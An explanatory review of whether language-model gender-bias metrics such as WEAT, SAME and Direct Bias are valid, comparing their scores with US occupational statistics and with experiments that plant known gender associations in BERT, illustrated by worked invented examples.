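# Validity of Language-Model Bias Metrics Against Occupational Statistics

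## Occupational statistics, bias scores and what makes a measure valid

Gender bias metrics for language models are formulas that turn a model's output into a score for how the model links occupations with women or men. Anyone who builds such a metric needs evidence that the score means what they think it means, and official employment statistics are the obvious comparison because the score is about jobs. But if a model links nurses with women about as strongly as employment statistics do, the result can be read in two ways. The metric may be accurate, because it has recovered a known fact about nursing, or the model may be biased, because it assumes an unnamed nurse is a woman. Both could be true. Which of them a study has shown depends on what it was meant to measure, and van der Wal, Bachmann and colleagues complained in *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (2022) that it is often unclear what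 existing metrics measure.

The workforce share of an occupation is the percentage of its workers who are women, according to official statistics. An association score is a number for how strongly a model links that occupation with women or men. A bias metric combines a model's scores for many occupations into one summary.

### How a model yields an association score

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. It first computes a raw score for each token. A function called softmax then exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their total, so that the probabilities are all positive and add up to 1. To produce text, a program draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it and runs the model again on the longer text.

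Researchers who can see a model's next-word probabilities can measure an association without having the model write anything. Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Language Models*, did this with a test adapted from BIG-bench, a large public collection of tasks for language models. Their template (a fixed test sentence into which different occupations go) was "{occupation} is". They looked up the probability that the next word would be one of eleven male words, such as "he", "his" or "boy", or one of eleven female counterparts, added up each list, and divided both sums by their joint total. In an invented example, the male words after "nurse is" have a combined probability of 0.002 and the female words 0.006, so the model's male share for nurses is 0.25 and its female share 0.75. The remaining 99.2% of the probability, on words like "a" or "responsible", is not counted. The score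 can therefore depend on a very small part of what the model would write, which is one reason to wonder whether it carries over to ordinary use.

Some companies do not release these probabilities. Lum and colleagues, for example, had no access to them for GPT-4 or Mixtral-8x7B. The alternative is to have the model write many short texts about a nurse and count how many of the nurses are women. Counting introduces its own errors. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, could not just count pronouns, because 15.9% of the narratives they used as a check were in the first person and contained no gendered pronoun. They had a second language model label the character's gender in each narrative instead. On 9,600 narratives whose prompts had stated the gender, the label matched in 90.5% of cases, gave the other gender in 5.5% and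 gave no gender in 4.0%.

The type of model tested also matters. A base model is trained only to predict text, using very large collections of it, so it continues whatever it receives. Post-training turns it into an assistant that follows instructions. Gadhia and colleagues used OLMo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, because its developers publish the model as it stood after each stage of training. Its post-training had three stages: imitation of about 2.1 million example pairs of instruction and response, then training on pairs of answers in which one is marked as better, then reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. An assistant will write a 300-word narrative about a carpenter when asked, but a base model may not, so the researchers gave the base model a first-person description to continue, which broke off at the start of the narrative. Any comparison made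 this way between a base model and an assistant is therefore also partly a comparison of two prompts.

### Where workforce shares come from

The usual source of occupational statistics is the Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of households in the United States. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes the survey's annual averages, including a table of several hundred detailed occupations with the number of people employed in each and the percentage who are women. In 2025, an estimated 163.5 million people were employed, 47.1% of them women. Women were 87.3% of registered nurses, 33.0% of chief executives and 3.1% of carpenters.

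These percentages are estimates from a sample, so they are less precise than their decimal places suggest. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes no percentage for occupations with fewer than 50,000 workers, so there is no official share for economists, physicists, actors or mathematicians. Some of the shares it does publish are plainly artefacts of rounding or of a small sample, such as the figures showing that 100.0% of skincare specialists and 0.0% of brickmasons are women. The 2025 averages also omit October, when a government shutdown stopped data collection, and the Bureau warns that they are not strictly comparable with those of other years.

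The survey's coverage is also limited. The table divides workers into women and everyone else, whom researchers read as men, so a study that uses it adopts the same division. Gadhia and colleagues say this is why they treat gender as binary, and acknowledge that their method cannot measure how models portray non-binary people. The table also covers only one country. Because it counts employment, it leaves out much of women's domestic work, as Kirk, Jun and colleagues pointed out in *Bias Out-of-the-Box* (2021).

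The most practical difficulty is matching the everyday words researchers use to test models with official occupational categories. There is no row for "scientist", but there are rows for chemists and materials scientists (31.1% women), biological scientists (47.8%) and medical scientists (55.6%). Gadhia and colleagues used the whole group of life, physical and social science occupations (49.4%), which is defensible, though the group also includes psychologists, laboratory technicians and safety inspectors.

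"Teacher" is even more ambiguous. Women are 97.1% of preschool and kindergarten teachers, 79.2% of elementary and middle school teachers, 56.5% of secondary school teachers and 52.3% of college and university teachers. If a model portrays 75% of teachers as women, its measured bias depends on which of these groups it is compared with. Its share of women is 22 points below that of preschool and kindergarten teachers, 23 points above that of college and university teachers, and within one point of the 74.4% for the broad group of education, training and library occupations.

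### Three reference points

Researchers need a reference point to judge from a score whether a model is biased, and the literature uses three. The first is equal shares, where the baseline is 50% women for every job and any departure from it counts as bias. The second is the workforce share, the percentage of women actually working in each job, so the baseline varies by job. The third is people's beliefs, which researchers measure by asking respondents how strongly they associate an occupation with women or men.

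*Assessing Gender Bias in LLMs* (2024) compared five models with all three. It used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when the two are identical. The study sensibly kept the perceptions of female and male respondents separate, because what people believe depends on who is asked. It also depends on when they are asked. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (Chen, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) used two benchmarks, the US workforce figures for 2023 and a set of stereotype ratings published in 2003. The Bureau updates its shares every year, but belief ratings change only when someone runs a new survey.

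The reference measures also differ in units. Kotek, Dockum and Sun (2023), in *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models*, compared models' choices with workforce percentages and with people's ratings on a scale from 1 to 7. A researcher can subtract a workforce share of 87% from a model's 95% and conclude that the model is 8 points too high, but cannot do the same with a rating of 5.8. Kotek and colleagues instead plotted the models' choices against each reference measure and looked at how closely the dots followed a straight line. A good fit shows that the model orders and spaces the jobs as people do, but not whether it exaggerates.

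The measured bias for nurses depends on the reference point. A model that makes 87% of its nurses women is 37 points from equal shares but very close to the workforce share. If respondents think nursing is more female than it is, the model understates the stereotype. Whether a model should match the workforce is a separate question. In *Measuring Normative and Descriptive Biases in Language Models Using Census Data*, Touileb, Øvrelid and Velldal (2023) distinguish between measuring alignment with an ideal distribution and with an observed one. Gadhia and colleagues say they use the American figures as a reference point, not a target.

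### Reliability and validity

Psychometrics is the branch of psychology that measures what nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence. Van der Wal and colleagues proposed that bias researchers borrow its concepts. The central one is the construct, the thing a researcher wants to learn about. An operationalisation is an observable stand-in for the construct. An IQ test operationalises intelligence, and the probability of "she" after "nurse is" might operationalise gender stereotyping in a model. The stand-in is always imperfect, and a model with twice the score is not necessarily twice as biased.

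Reliability is the degree to which differences between scores reflect differences between the things measured rather than random error. Van der Wal and colleagues compare a ruler fixed to a wall with a tape measure held against a person's back. Both measure height, but the ruler gives more consistent results. In bias metrics, random error comes from details that should be irrelevant, and psychometrics has a separate check for each kind of detail.

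Internal consistency is the extent to which the items within one test agree with one another, for example the templates that a metric averages over. Researchers can check it by splitting the templates into two halves and comparing the results. Cronbach's alpha, the usual statistic, approximates the average over all possible splits. Parallel-form reliability is the agreement between two versions of a test that are meant to be equivalent, such as the same sentences under two differently worded instructions. Test–retest reliability is the agreement between repeated measurements. To repeat a measurement on a language model, researchers can retrain the model from a different random starting point or on another sample of the same data, or measure it at neighbouring steps late in its training. Where human annotators rate the test sentences, inter-rater reliability is the extent to which they agree.

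Low reliability is harder to interpret in a bias metric than in a ruler. If two models that differ only in their random starting point get different bias scores, the metric may be noisy, or the models may really differ in bias. High reliability is not enough by itself, because it can be easy to achieve. Van der Wal and colleagues note that a test made of copies of a single item would be perfectly consistent.

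Construct validity is the degree to which differences in scores correspond to differences in the construct. No single test establishes it, so researchers gather several kinds of evidence. Convergent validity is the extent to which a metric correlates with related measures, such as other metrics of the same bias, stereotypes that psychologists have documented, or harm when people use the model. Divergent validity is the extent to which the metric is unrelated to things it should not depend on, especially the model's general ability. A small model that cannot parse a test question may answer at random, favour neither gender, and so appear fair.

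In psychometrics, criterion validity usually means how well a score agrees with, or predicts, some outcome outside the test. It is called concurrent validity if the outcome is available at the same time as the score, and predictive validity if the outcome comes later, as when a child's mathematics test score predicts job performance. Van der Wal and colleagues mention criterion validity only in passing and regard the concurrent and predictive kinds as largely overlapping with convergent and divergent validity. Separating criterion from convergent validity is still useful here, because the workforce share can be treated either as an outcome or as another measure of the same construct.

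If the construct is a model's picture of who does which job, the workforce share is close to being the criterion itself, and a metric that recovers it is doing well. If the construct is instead stereotyping, the share is only a stand-in for what people believe, and agreement with it is convergent evidence at best. Van der Wal and colleagues treat the comparison as convergent evidence, but warn that more women than men might do a job that people still see as male. A job might also be heavily stereotyped although its workforce is only slightly lopsided, in which case the official figure would match the stereotype's direction but understate its strength.

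Another difficulty in checking bias scores against occupational statistics is that nobody knows in advance how strongly the two should agree, because there is no reason to expect a model to reproduce human biases perfectly. This problem seems to me to have no easy answer.

A correlation of 0.9 with workforce shares is therefore not necessarily better evidence that a bias metric is valid than a correlation of 0.7. If popular stereotypes differ from the actual workforce, a stereotyping metric that tracked workforce shares exactly would be measuring the makeup of the workforce rather than the stereotypes.

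### Three formulas and five jobs

Lum and colleagues collected three metrics from earlier work and wrote them in a common form. For each occupation, p(male) and p(female) are the model's two shares, which add up to 1. Where an occupation has a majority gender, p(stereotypical) is the share the model gives to that gender and p(anti-stereotypical) the share it gives to the other. Each metric is an average over occupations:

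- neutrality score = mean of |p(male) − p(female)|
- skew = mean of (p(male) − p(female))
- stereotype score = mean of (p(stereotypical) − p(anti-stereotypical))

The neutrality score runs from 0, when the model associates every job equally with men and women, to 1, when it associates each job entirely with one gender, so a higher score means a less neutral model. Skew is signed, so a lean towards men in one job can cancel a lean towards women in another, and a negative value means that the model leans towards women overall. The stereotype score is the only one of the three that draws on official statistics, and it uses only which gender is the majority in each job. It therefore treats preschool teachers, at 97.1% women, and photographers, at 50.7%, as equally female jobs.

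An invented example shows how far these metrics can part company with each other and with the workforce. Take five jobs with workforce shares of 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10%. (Licensed practical nurses, waiters, photographers, architects and electrical engineers come close to these values in the 2025 table.) Three models give the following percentages of women:

| Workforce share | Model A | Model B | Model C |
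|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 95 | 100 | 50 |
| 70 | 85 | 100 | 50 |
| 50 | 75 | 50 | 50 |
| 30 | 65 | 0 | 50 |
| 10 | 55 | 0 | 50 |

Model A assigns women a majority in every occupation but ranks the occupations correctly by their share of women. Model B assigns each occupation entirely to the gender that holds the majority in it. Model C gives the same gender split for every occupation.

The correlation coefficient r measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. It equals 1 when they fit a rising line perfectly. The calculation starts with each number's difference from the average of its own set. It multiplies these differences pair by pair, adds up the products, and divides the total by the square root of the product of the two sums of squared differences. For model B, r is 6,000 / √(4,000 × 10,000), or 0.95. Model A's shares are exactly 50 plus half the workforce share,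 so r is 1. Model C's numbers are all the same, so the calculation gives zero divided by zero and r is undefined.

The mean error is a simpler measure. Model A misses the five workforce shares by 5, 15, 25, 35 and 45 percentage points, an average of 25. The mean error is 16 points for model B and 24 for model C.

Skew is the mean difference between a model's male and female shares across the five jobs. Model A's differences (male minus female) are −0.90, −0.70, −0.50, −0.30 and −0.10, so its skew is −0.50. The neutrality score averages the absolute differences, which gives 0.50 for model A because all five have the same sign. Model B's differences are −1, −1, 0, 1 and 1, so its skew is 0 but its neutrality score is 0.80. The stereotype score must exclude the evenly divided job. The last row of the table adds a model that copies the workforce exactly.

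| Model | Correlation | Mean error (points) | Skew | Neutrality score | Stereotype score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 25 | −0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.95 | 16 | 0 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| C | undefined | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Exact copy | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.60 |

Among models A, B and C, A has the best correlation, B the smallest error and C the best neutrality score. Model A can have both a perfect correlation and the largest error of the three because r does not change when a model shifts all its shares upwards or squeezes them together. A correlation with workforce shares therefore cannot, on its own, distinguish model A from the exact copy. Their neutrality scores are also nearly the same, at 0.50 and 0.48, although most of model A's electrical engineers are women, compared with one in ten of the copy's.

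Skew can also be read in different ways. A skew of 0 seems ideal, and models B and C both have it. Lum and colleagues, however, chose the model with the lowest value as the least biased, even where that value was negative. By that rule, model A ranks first, and a model that wrote only about women, with a skew of −1, would rank above all of them. The choice of jobs also affects skew. Over a list of building trades, a model that reproduced the workforce exactly would have a skew close to +1.

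Model C's perfect neutrality score of zero could mean that the model learned to treat the genders evenly, or that it is too weak to connect occupations with gender at all, which is again the problem of divergent validity. In practice, Model C would not score zero if researchers estimated the gender shares from sampled texts, because small samples seldom split evenly and the score counts every imbalance, in either direction, as a departure from equality. Lum and colleagues generated 30 texts per occupation for most of their models and 64 for the others. A perfectly even-handed model would score about 0.14 on average with 30 texts per occupation and about 0.10 with 64.

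## Word-vector scores: the census comparison and a test with planted bias

Before chat models existed, researchers measured gender associations in language technology with word vectors. A word vector (or word embedding) is a list of numbers, typically about 300, that represents one word. An algorithm computes the list from the words that appear nearby in a huge collection of text, so two words used in similar contexts get similar vectors. The vector for "nurse" is close to the one for "hospital", and it may also be closer to the one for "she" than to the one for "he". Two studies that compared this closeness with employment figures made labour statistics the usual check on a bias score.

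### The association score and WEAT

The standard measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It equals the sum of the products of the vectors' corresponding numbers, divided by the product of the vectors' lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

Vectors of two numbers are enough for an invented example. Let "nurse" be (3, 4), which has length √(9 + 16) = 5, and let "woman" be (5, 12), which has length 13. Their cosine is (3 × 5 + 4 × 12) / (5 × 13) = 63/65, or 0.97. The other gendered words work the same way:

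| Word | Vector | Cosine with "nurse" |
|---|---|---|
| she | (0, 1) | 0.80 |
| woman | (5, 12) | 0.97 |
| he | (1, 0) | 0.60 |
| man | (12, 5) | 0.86 |

The association score is the mean cosine with the female words minus the mean cosine with the male words. For "nurse", it is 0.885 − 0.731, or about 0.15, so the word leans female. The score averages over several gendered words because any single word has other meanings and uses that affect its vector.

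In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017) built the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) on this score. They based it on the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words into paired categories as fast as they can. If people are quicker when "flower" shares a key with "pleasant" than when "insect" does, they presumably associate flowers with pleasantness. WEAT uses cosine similarity in place of reaction time.

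A WEAT for occupations uses two lists of gendered words and two equally long lists of jobs, such as nurse, teacher and librarian against programmer, engineer and scientist. The researcher computes the association score of every job. The effect size, which cannot exceed 2, is the mean score of the first job list minus the mean score of the second, divided by the standard deviation of all the job scores.

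A permutation test gives the p-value. The researcher pools the jobs, splits them into two equal groups in every possible way, and counts how often a split produces a larger difference than the original lists did. Two lists of eight words allow 12,870 splits. If very few of them produce a larger difference, chance is a poor explanation for the original one.

Caliskan and colleagues found an effect size of 1.81 when they tested whether women's names were closer than men's to family words and further from career words. The corresponding psychological test, taken by about 39,000 people, had produced an effect size of 0.72. The two numbers are not comparable, as the researchers stressed, because the subjects of a WEAT are words rather than people. Its p-value measures how neatly the chosen words fall into two groups, not how much the people who wrote the text differ from one another.

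WEAT also requires researchers to decide beforehand which jobs belong together. *Gender bias, social bias, and representation*, a study of Bollywood and Hollywood, compared twelve words including "captain", "magician" and "boss" with twelve including "nurse", "nanny" and "socialite". A test on such lists can confirm a stereotype the researcher already has in mind, but it does not survey occupations, and several of these words have no workforce share to compare with the score.

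WEAT needs a single vector for each word, but newer models such as BERT, which Google released in 2018, give a word a different vector in every sentence. May and colleagues (2019) devised the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT) to get around this. They put each WEAT word into a bland sentence such as "This is a nurse", took the model's vector for the whole sentence and applied the WEAT formulas unchanged. Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2021) note in *Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings* that the results were rather inconsistent, and May and colleagues emphasised that the test can reveal a bias but cannot establish that there is none.

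### Fifty occupations and a correlation of 0.90

Caliskan and colleagues compared word vectors with real jobs using a procedure they called the Word Embedding Factual Association Test, which does not need two opposing lists of occupations. They divided each occupation's association score by the standard deviation of that occupation's cosines with all the gendered words. (For the invented nurse example, this gives 0.154 / 0.134, or about 1.15.) They then measured how well the result predicted the workforce share.

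The vectors came from GloVe, a ready-made set computed from 840 billion tokens of web text. The workforce shares were 2015 figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The correlation across 50 occupations was 0.90.

The preprint, Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, lists the occupation words. GloVe has no vectors for phrases, so the researchers shortened official titles to one word, turning "chemical engineer" into "engineer", and dropped those they could not shorten. The list has clear cases like "plumber" and "librarian", but also "worker", "officer", "specialist" and "technician", which cover jobs with very different workforces. Such a good fit is a little surprising with words this loose. The fit also did not depend on one set of vectors. When the researchers repeated the work with word2vec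 vectors trained on Google News articles, the occupations' scores correlated at 0.88 with those from GloVe.

The researchers concluded from the 0.90 that word vectors contain knowledge about who does which job as well as stereotyped biases. They described the association as "veridical", meaning true to the facts. Their conclusion was about the vectors, and to reach it they assumed the score was valid. They did not offer the labour statistics as proof that WEAT measures bias.

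### A century of census data

Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2018) wanted to use word vectors to track attitudes in past periods for which few surveys exist. In *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes*, they argued that a close match with census data "validates the use of embeddings in such work".

Their score differs slightly from WEAT's. They averaged the female word vectors and the male word vectors separately, measured the straight-line distance from an occupation's vector to each average, and subtracted one distance from the other. In most cases the score correlated above 0.95 with a version that used cosines.

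With the Google News vectors and figures for 2015, r², the proportion of the variation that a straight line accounts for, was 0.499. The correlation, which is the square root of r², was about 0.71. Among professional occupations, such as nurse, engineer and judge, it was about 0.77. Garg and colleagues also checked where the line runs, which a correlation cannot show. It passed close to zero for occupations with equal numbers of women and men, so the scores roughly matched the balance point as well as the order of the occupations.

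The historical part used nine sets of vectors, one for each decade from the 1910s to the 1990s, which other researchers had computed from Google Books and a corpus of historical American English. The census shares came from a database that codes jobs from every year by the 1950 categories. The correlation between the vector scores and the census shares was statistically significant in every decade, but r² was as low as 0.123, a correlation of 0.35. In each decade, occupations with as many women as men were closer to the male words, rather than equally close to the male and female words.

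Garg and colleagues then fitted one line to all the decades together, with an r² of 0.236. Letting the line shift from decade to decade raised this only to 0.298. They concluded that a given score corresponds to about the same workforce share in every decade. That conclusion seems too strong, since the line leaves three quarters of the variation unexplained. The averages are more convincing, because from the 1950s to the 1990s the average score over all occupations moved steadily away from the male words as women's share of those occupations rose.

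The study's most informative comparison used crowdworkers' ratings of how stereotypically male or female a set of occupations was. For occupations with both ratings and workforce data, the vector scores correlated more strongly with the ratings (r² of 0.655) than with the workforce shares (0.452). Garg and colleagues then removed from both the scores and the ratings whatever the workforce shares could predict. The remainders correlated at 0.81, about as strongly as the original scores and ratings. So when people rate a job as more female than its workforce share predicts, its vector score tends to be more female than predicted too.

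This is better evidence than any correlation with the census that the score measures stereotyping, although the crowdworkers may not represent the American public, a limitation noted in the study.

*Relating Word Embedding Gender Biases to Gender Gaps* (2019) extended the method by correlating the bias of word vectors from Twitter posts with 23 statistical gender gaps in education, politics, economics and health, across 51 US regions and 99 countries.

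### What a weak correlation leaves open

A high correlation with workforce shares requires that the score pick up the associations in the vectors and that the vectors reflect the gender make-up of real jobs, which they can only get from the text. If the correlation is low, at least one of these conditions has failed, but we can't tell which from the correlation alone.

In the decade for which Garg and colleagues found an r² of 0.123, the score may have been noisy, because the books of a single decade contain far fewer words than the modern web and yield less precise vectors. Or the score may have measured the books well, but the books didn't accurately reflect who did which job. A novelist in 1920 didn't have to depict typists and machinists in proportion to their numbers. Garg and colleagues warn that the written text of 1910 may not reflect popular attitudes of the time.

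The same uncertainty applies to Caliskan and colleagues' test of first names. They took 50 names that both women and men bear, such as Taylor and Leslie, and correlated the names' association scores with the percentage of bearers who were women. The correlation was 0.84, lower than for jobs, "perhaps because of the age of our name data", which came from the 1990 census. That explanation is plausible, but it makes the statistics themselves a third possible cause, and the correlation gives no reason to favour it over the other two.

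The difference between 0.90 for Caliskan and colleagues and 0.71 for Garg and colleagues is no easier to explain, because the two studies used different vectors, formulas and lists of occupations.

The problem is especially serious when a developer has tried to remove gender associations from a model. A low correlation between the metric's scores and workforce statistics could then mean that the removal worked or that the metric is broken. To tell which, a researcher needs to test the metric on a model whose associations are known in advance.

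### Planting known shares in BERT

Schröder and colleagues made such models from BERT, a masked language model, which means it is trained to predict words hidden from a sentence. They took an already trained BERT and trained it further on sentences about 258 occupations, controlling how often each occupation appeared with "he" and with "she".

They first drew a male share for each occupation at random, regardless of the real share, so nurses could be 60% male. They put each occupation into 30 templates, such as "the nurse enjoyed [blank] lunch", and filled the blanks with male or female pronouns according to the occupation's share. This produced more than 7,700 sentences. During training they hid only the pronouns, which forced BERT to learn the shares.

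The researchers set the average male share across all occupations to eleven values from 25% to 75%, and the spread around the average to six values. They trained five models for each of the 66 combinations, 330 in all. To check whether a model had learned the shares, they put the occupations into 20 new templates and measured the probabilities of male and female pronouns. They counted a model as having learned the shares if these probabilities matched them with an r² above 0.7.

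The pronoun probabilities show that such a model contains the associations, so if a metric fails to recover the shares, the metric is at fault.

*Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) introduced Direct Bias, one of the metrics tested. It treats gender as a direction in the vector space, which can be estimated by subtracting the vector for "she" from the vector for "he". A more reliable estimate uses many such pairs and principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the vectors vary most. Direct Bias is the average absolute value of the cosine between each occupation's vector and this direction, so it does not show which gender an occupation leans towards.

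Schröder and colleagues' own metric, SAME, is closer to WEAT. It scales each female and male vector to length 1, averages each group, and takes the cosine between an occupation and the difference of the two averages. This equals the WEAT association score divided by the length of that difference. For the invented nurse the length is 1.09, so SAME gives 0.154 / 1.09 = 0.14. The score for a whole set of occupations is the average of these values, again after dropping their signs.

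The table gives the main results for the three metrics and, as a yardstick, for the pronoun probabilities.

| Test | WEAT | SAME | Direct Bias | Pronoun probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average r² with the planted shares, occupation by occupation | about 0.4 | about 0.4 | about 0.1 | above 0.7 (required) |
| Relative difference between models with the same planted shares (lower is better) | 0.150 | 0.121 | 0.306 | 0.096 |
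| Average change in the overall score when half the occupations are left out, as a fraction of its range | 0.0397 | 0.0016 | 0.0018 | not tested |

WEAT and SAME have the same result in the first row because, within any one model, their scores for single occupations differ only by a constant factor. That result, 0.4, is an average across models. The scores recovered the planted shares well for some models and badly for others, and a user who did not know the shares could not have told the two groups apart. Schröder and colleagues suggest that some models store the association in a way that affects the choice of pronoun but does not show up in cosines.

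Direct Bias did worse because it finds its gender direction with principal component analysis, which picks out the direction in which the words vary most. If the female words differ more among themselves than they do from the male words, that direction will not be gender. The direction was on average 11 degrees away from the simple average that SAME uses in models where Direct Bias did about as well as SAME, and nearly 18 degrees away in models where it did worse.

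An r² of 0.4 is much lower than the 0.81 implied by Caliskan and colleagues' correlation of 0.90. Nearly the same association score therefore agreed better with the American labour market than with associations that researchers had deliberately put into the model. Part of the gap must come from the change from GloVe to BERT, but I suspect the census comparison was also an easier test. In ordinary text, everything that goes with a mostly female job (the names of the people who do it, the adjectives, the other jobs nearby) pushes its vector in the same direction. Schröder and colleagues changed only pronouns, in a model that had already learned the ordinary associations and may have kept some of them. If the census comparison was easier, a high correlation with workforce shares partly reflects how many gender cues natural text contains, and it overstates how precisely the score would detect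 a specific change, such as the effect of an attempt to remove bias.

### Why the WEAT effect size misleads

WEAT's worst result in the table is its sensitivity to the choice of occupations, which was more than ten times that of the other metrics. Schröder and colleagues trace this sensitivity to WEAT's formula, and their proofs hold for any model.

The score of a single occupation has no fixed scale, because the highest score any word can reach depends on how far apart the gendered words are. If the vectors for "she" and "he" are 20 degrees apart, no association score based on that pair can exceed 0.35, but if they are 90 degrees apart, the limit is 1.41. A score of 0.3 is close to the maximum in the first case and about a fifth of it in the second, so the raw scores of two such models cannot be meaningfully compared. SAME divides by the distance between the gendered words to remove this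 effect. A score of zero is reliable in both metrics, because a word gets it only if it is equally similar to the two lists.

The effect size, by contrast, has a fixed range, but its value can be badly misleading, even when it is zero. Four invented sets of scores show how. Each set contains two typically female and two typically male jobs, and a positive score means that a job leans female.

| Case | Female jobs | Male jobs | Effect size |
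|---|---|---|---|
| Clear stereotypes of unequal strength | 0.15, 0.05 | −0.05, −0.15 | 1.79 |
| Tiny but uniform stereotypes | 0.01, 0.01 | −0.01, −0.01 | 2.00 |
| As in the first case, with every job shifted towards men | −0.05, −0.15 | −0.25, −0.35 | 1.79 |
| Strong associations that cut across the two lists | 0.15, −0.15 | 0.05, −0.05 | 0 |

The second model hardly associates the jobs with gender at all, yet it gets the maximum effect size. The formula divides by the standard deviation of the scores, so the size of the associations cancels out and only their uniformity within each list counts. The third model leans male for every job, but the effect size does not change because the subtraction removes any shift common to all the scores. WEAT therefore does not detect skew, in the sense used earlier. The fourth model gets a zero although all four jobs have associations, two of them strong.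 If every job had the same score, however biased, the calculation would divide zero by zero.

Schröder and colleagues open their argument with an example from BERT. Comparing footballer and bishop with hairdresser and sociologist gave an effect size of 1.73. When they swapped in jobs with stronger individual associations, such as nurse for sociologist, it dropped to about zero. The near-zero result looks like a slip. A more lopsided set of jobs can lower the effect size, as the first two rows of the table show, but for four jobs the formula cannot give less than about 1.15 as long as both jobs in one pair lean further towards men than both jobs in the other.

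The test of the overall scores also put WEAT at some disadvantage. WEAT needs the 258 occupations sorted into two lists, and the researchers sorted them by real-world stereotype ratings even though they had planted the shares at random, so the lists did not match the bias in the models. SAME needs no sorting, and it tracked the spread of the pronoun probabilities and their average distance from equality better than WEAT did. Direct Bias did badly on both measures, and the standard deviation of the SAME scores did best. For skew, meaning whether a model leans towards men or women overall, only the average of the signed SAME scores gave a significant result. Its r² was just 0.21, so cosines appear to be a weak guide to skew.

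Schröder and colleagues advise treating a large WEAT effect with a low p-value as proof that a stereotype is present, and drawing no conclusion from a small effect. That rules out a common practice of running the test before and after debiasing and reporting the drop.

Gonen and Goldberg (2019) had gone further and doubted cosine metrics in general. They found that a simple classifier could still sort words into the old stereotypically male and female groups after treatments had removed the measured association with gender. Schröder and colleagues reply that the treatments may have been incomplete, or that the classifier may have used other differences between the groups that correlate with gender, such as the type of work. Both replies are reasonable, but none of the cosine metrics fully captured the planted bias in Schröder and colleagues' own experiment. They recommend also testing a model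 in its actual application. A separate literature compares the two kinds of test.

### Planting a gender ratio instead

In *Comparing Intrinsic Gender Bias Evaluation Measures without using Human Annotated Examples*, Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2023) used planted bias to rank five metrics for masked models. Kaneko and Bollegala had earlier ranked such metrics by their agreement with people who had labelled sentences as stereotyped. Such labelling is expensive and has to be repeated for every language.

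The new method requires only a list of gendered words and a large body of text. The researchers collected two million sentences that contained a male word and no female one, and two million that contained a female word and no male one. They mixed these in eleven proportions, from all female to all male in steps of 10%, and trained BERT further on each mixture. They did this with news and with books, then repeated it with ALBERT, a more compact relative of BERT. A good metric's scores should rise with the proportion of male sentences. The table shows the correlations.

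| Metric | BERT, news | BERT, books | ALBERT, news | ALBERT, books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template-based score | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| StereoSet score | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| CrowS-Pairs score | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| All Unmasked Likelihood (AUL) | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| AUL with attention weights | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.42 |

The template-based score uses the probabilities of gendered words in fixed sentences. The other four compare the probabilities that a model assigns to stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences. People wrote these sentences for the purpose, so the metrics still depend on human work, although ranking them does not. The ranking of these four matched the one based on human labels for BERT, and for ALBERT it differed only in the order of the StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs scores.

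The order of the metrics is more persuasive than the correlations themselves. With eleven models per column, a correlation has to reach about 0.60 to be significant at the 5% level, and only the highest of the twenty values comes near that. Kaneko and Bollegala developed the two best metrics themselves, and the team that tested SAME had also developed it. This does not make either result wrong, but a replication by researchers who did not design any of the metrics would be useful.

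Unlike Schröder and colleagues, Kaneko and colleagues planted bias by changing how often men and women appear in the text, without changing which jobs they do there. A model trained only on sentences about men will rate "he" as more likely than "she" for nurses and carpenters alike. It would be reasonable for a metric of occupational stereotyping not to measure this skew.

This may explain an odd disagreement between the two experiments. Schröder and colleagues used pronoun probabilities in templates as their standard of truth, while Kaneko and colleagues ranked a score built from such probabilities last. Yet Kaneko and colleagues also used templates to confirm that their planting had worked. In sentences of the form "[blank] is a writer", the average raw probability of "he" rose with the proportion of male sentences, as it should. The template-based score, however, compares the probability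 of "he" for a given occupation with the model's general preference for "he", and the planting had changed that general preference.

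## Masked language models against the censuses of four countries

Masked models such as BERT are trained to predict hidden words, so researchers can test them by hiding the gendered word in a sentence such as "[blank] is a carpenter" and comparing the probabilities the model assigns to "he" and "she".

### What the job adds to the probability of "he"

BERT may give "he" a higher probability than "she" whatever the job is. Kurita, Vyas and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations*, therefore measured how much the job changes the probability of the gendered word. They first hid only the gendered word and recorded its probability. Then they hid the job as well, leaving "[blank] is a [blank]", and recorded the gendered word's probability again. This second number is the word's prior probability, its probability given only the sentence structure. The association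 is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the first probability to the second, and the log-probability score is the association for "he" minus that for "she".

BERT gives "he" a probability of 0.615 in "[blank] is a doctor", according to *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues, 2021). The other numbers in this example are invented.

| | "he" | "she" |
|---|---|---|
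| Probability with "doctor" visible | 0.615 | 0.205 |
| Probability with the job hidden | 0.48 | 0.08 |
| Logarithm of the ratio | 0.25 | 0.94 |

The score is 0.25 − 0.94 = −0.69, so "doctor" counts as female-leaning, even though the model is three times as likely to write "he" as "she". The score is negative because the model was six times as likely to write "he" when the job was hidden, and the word "doctor" halved that ratio.

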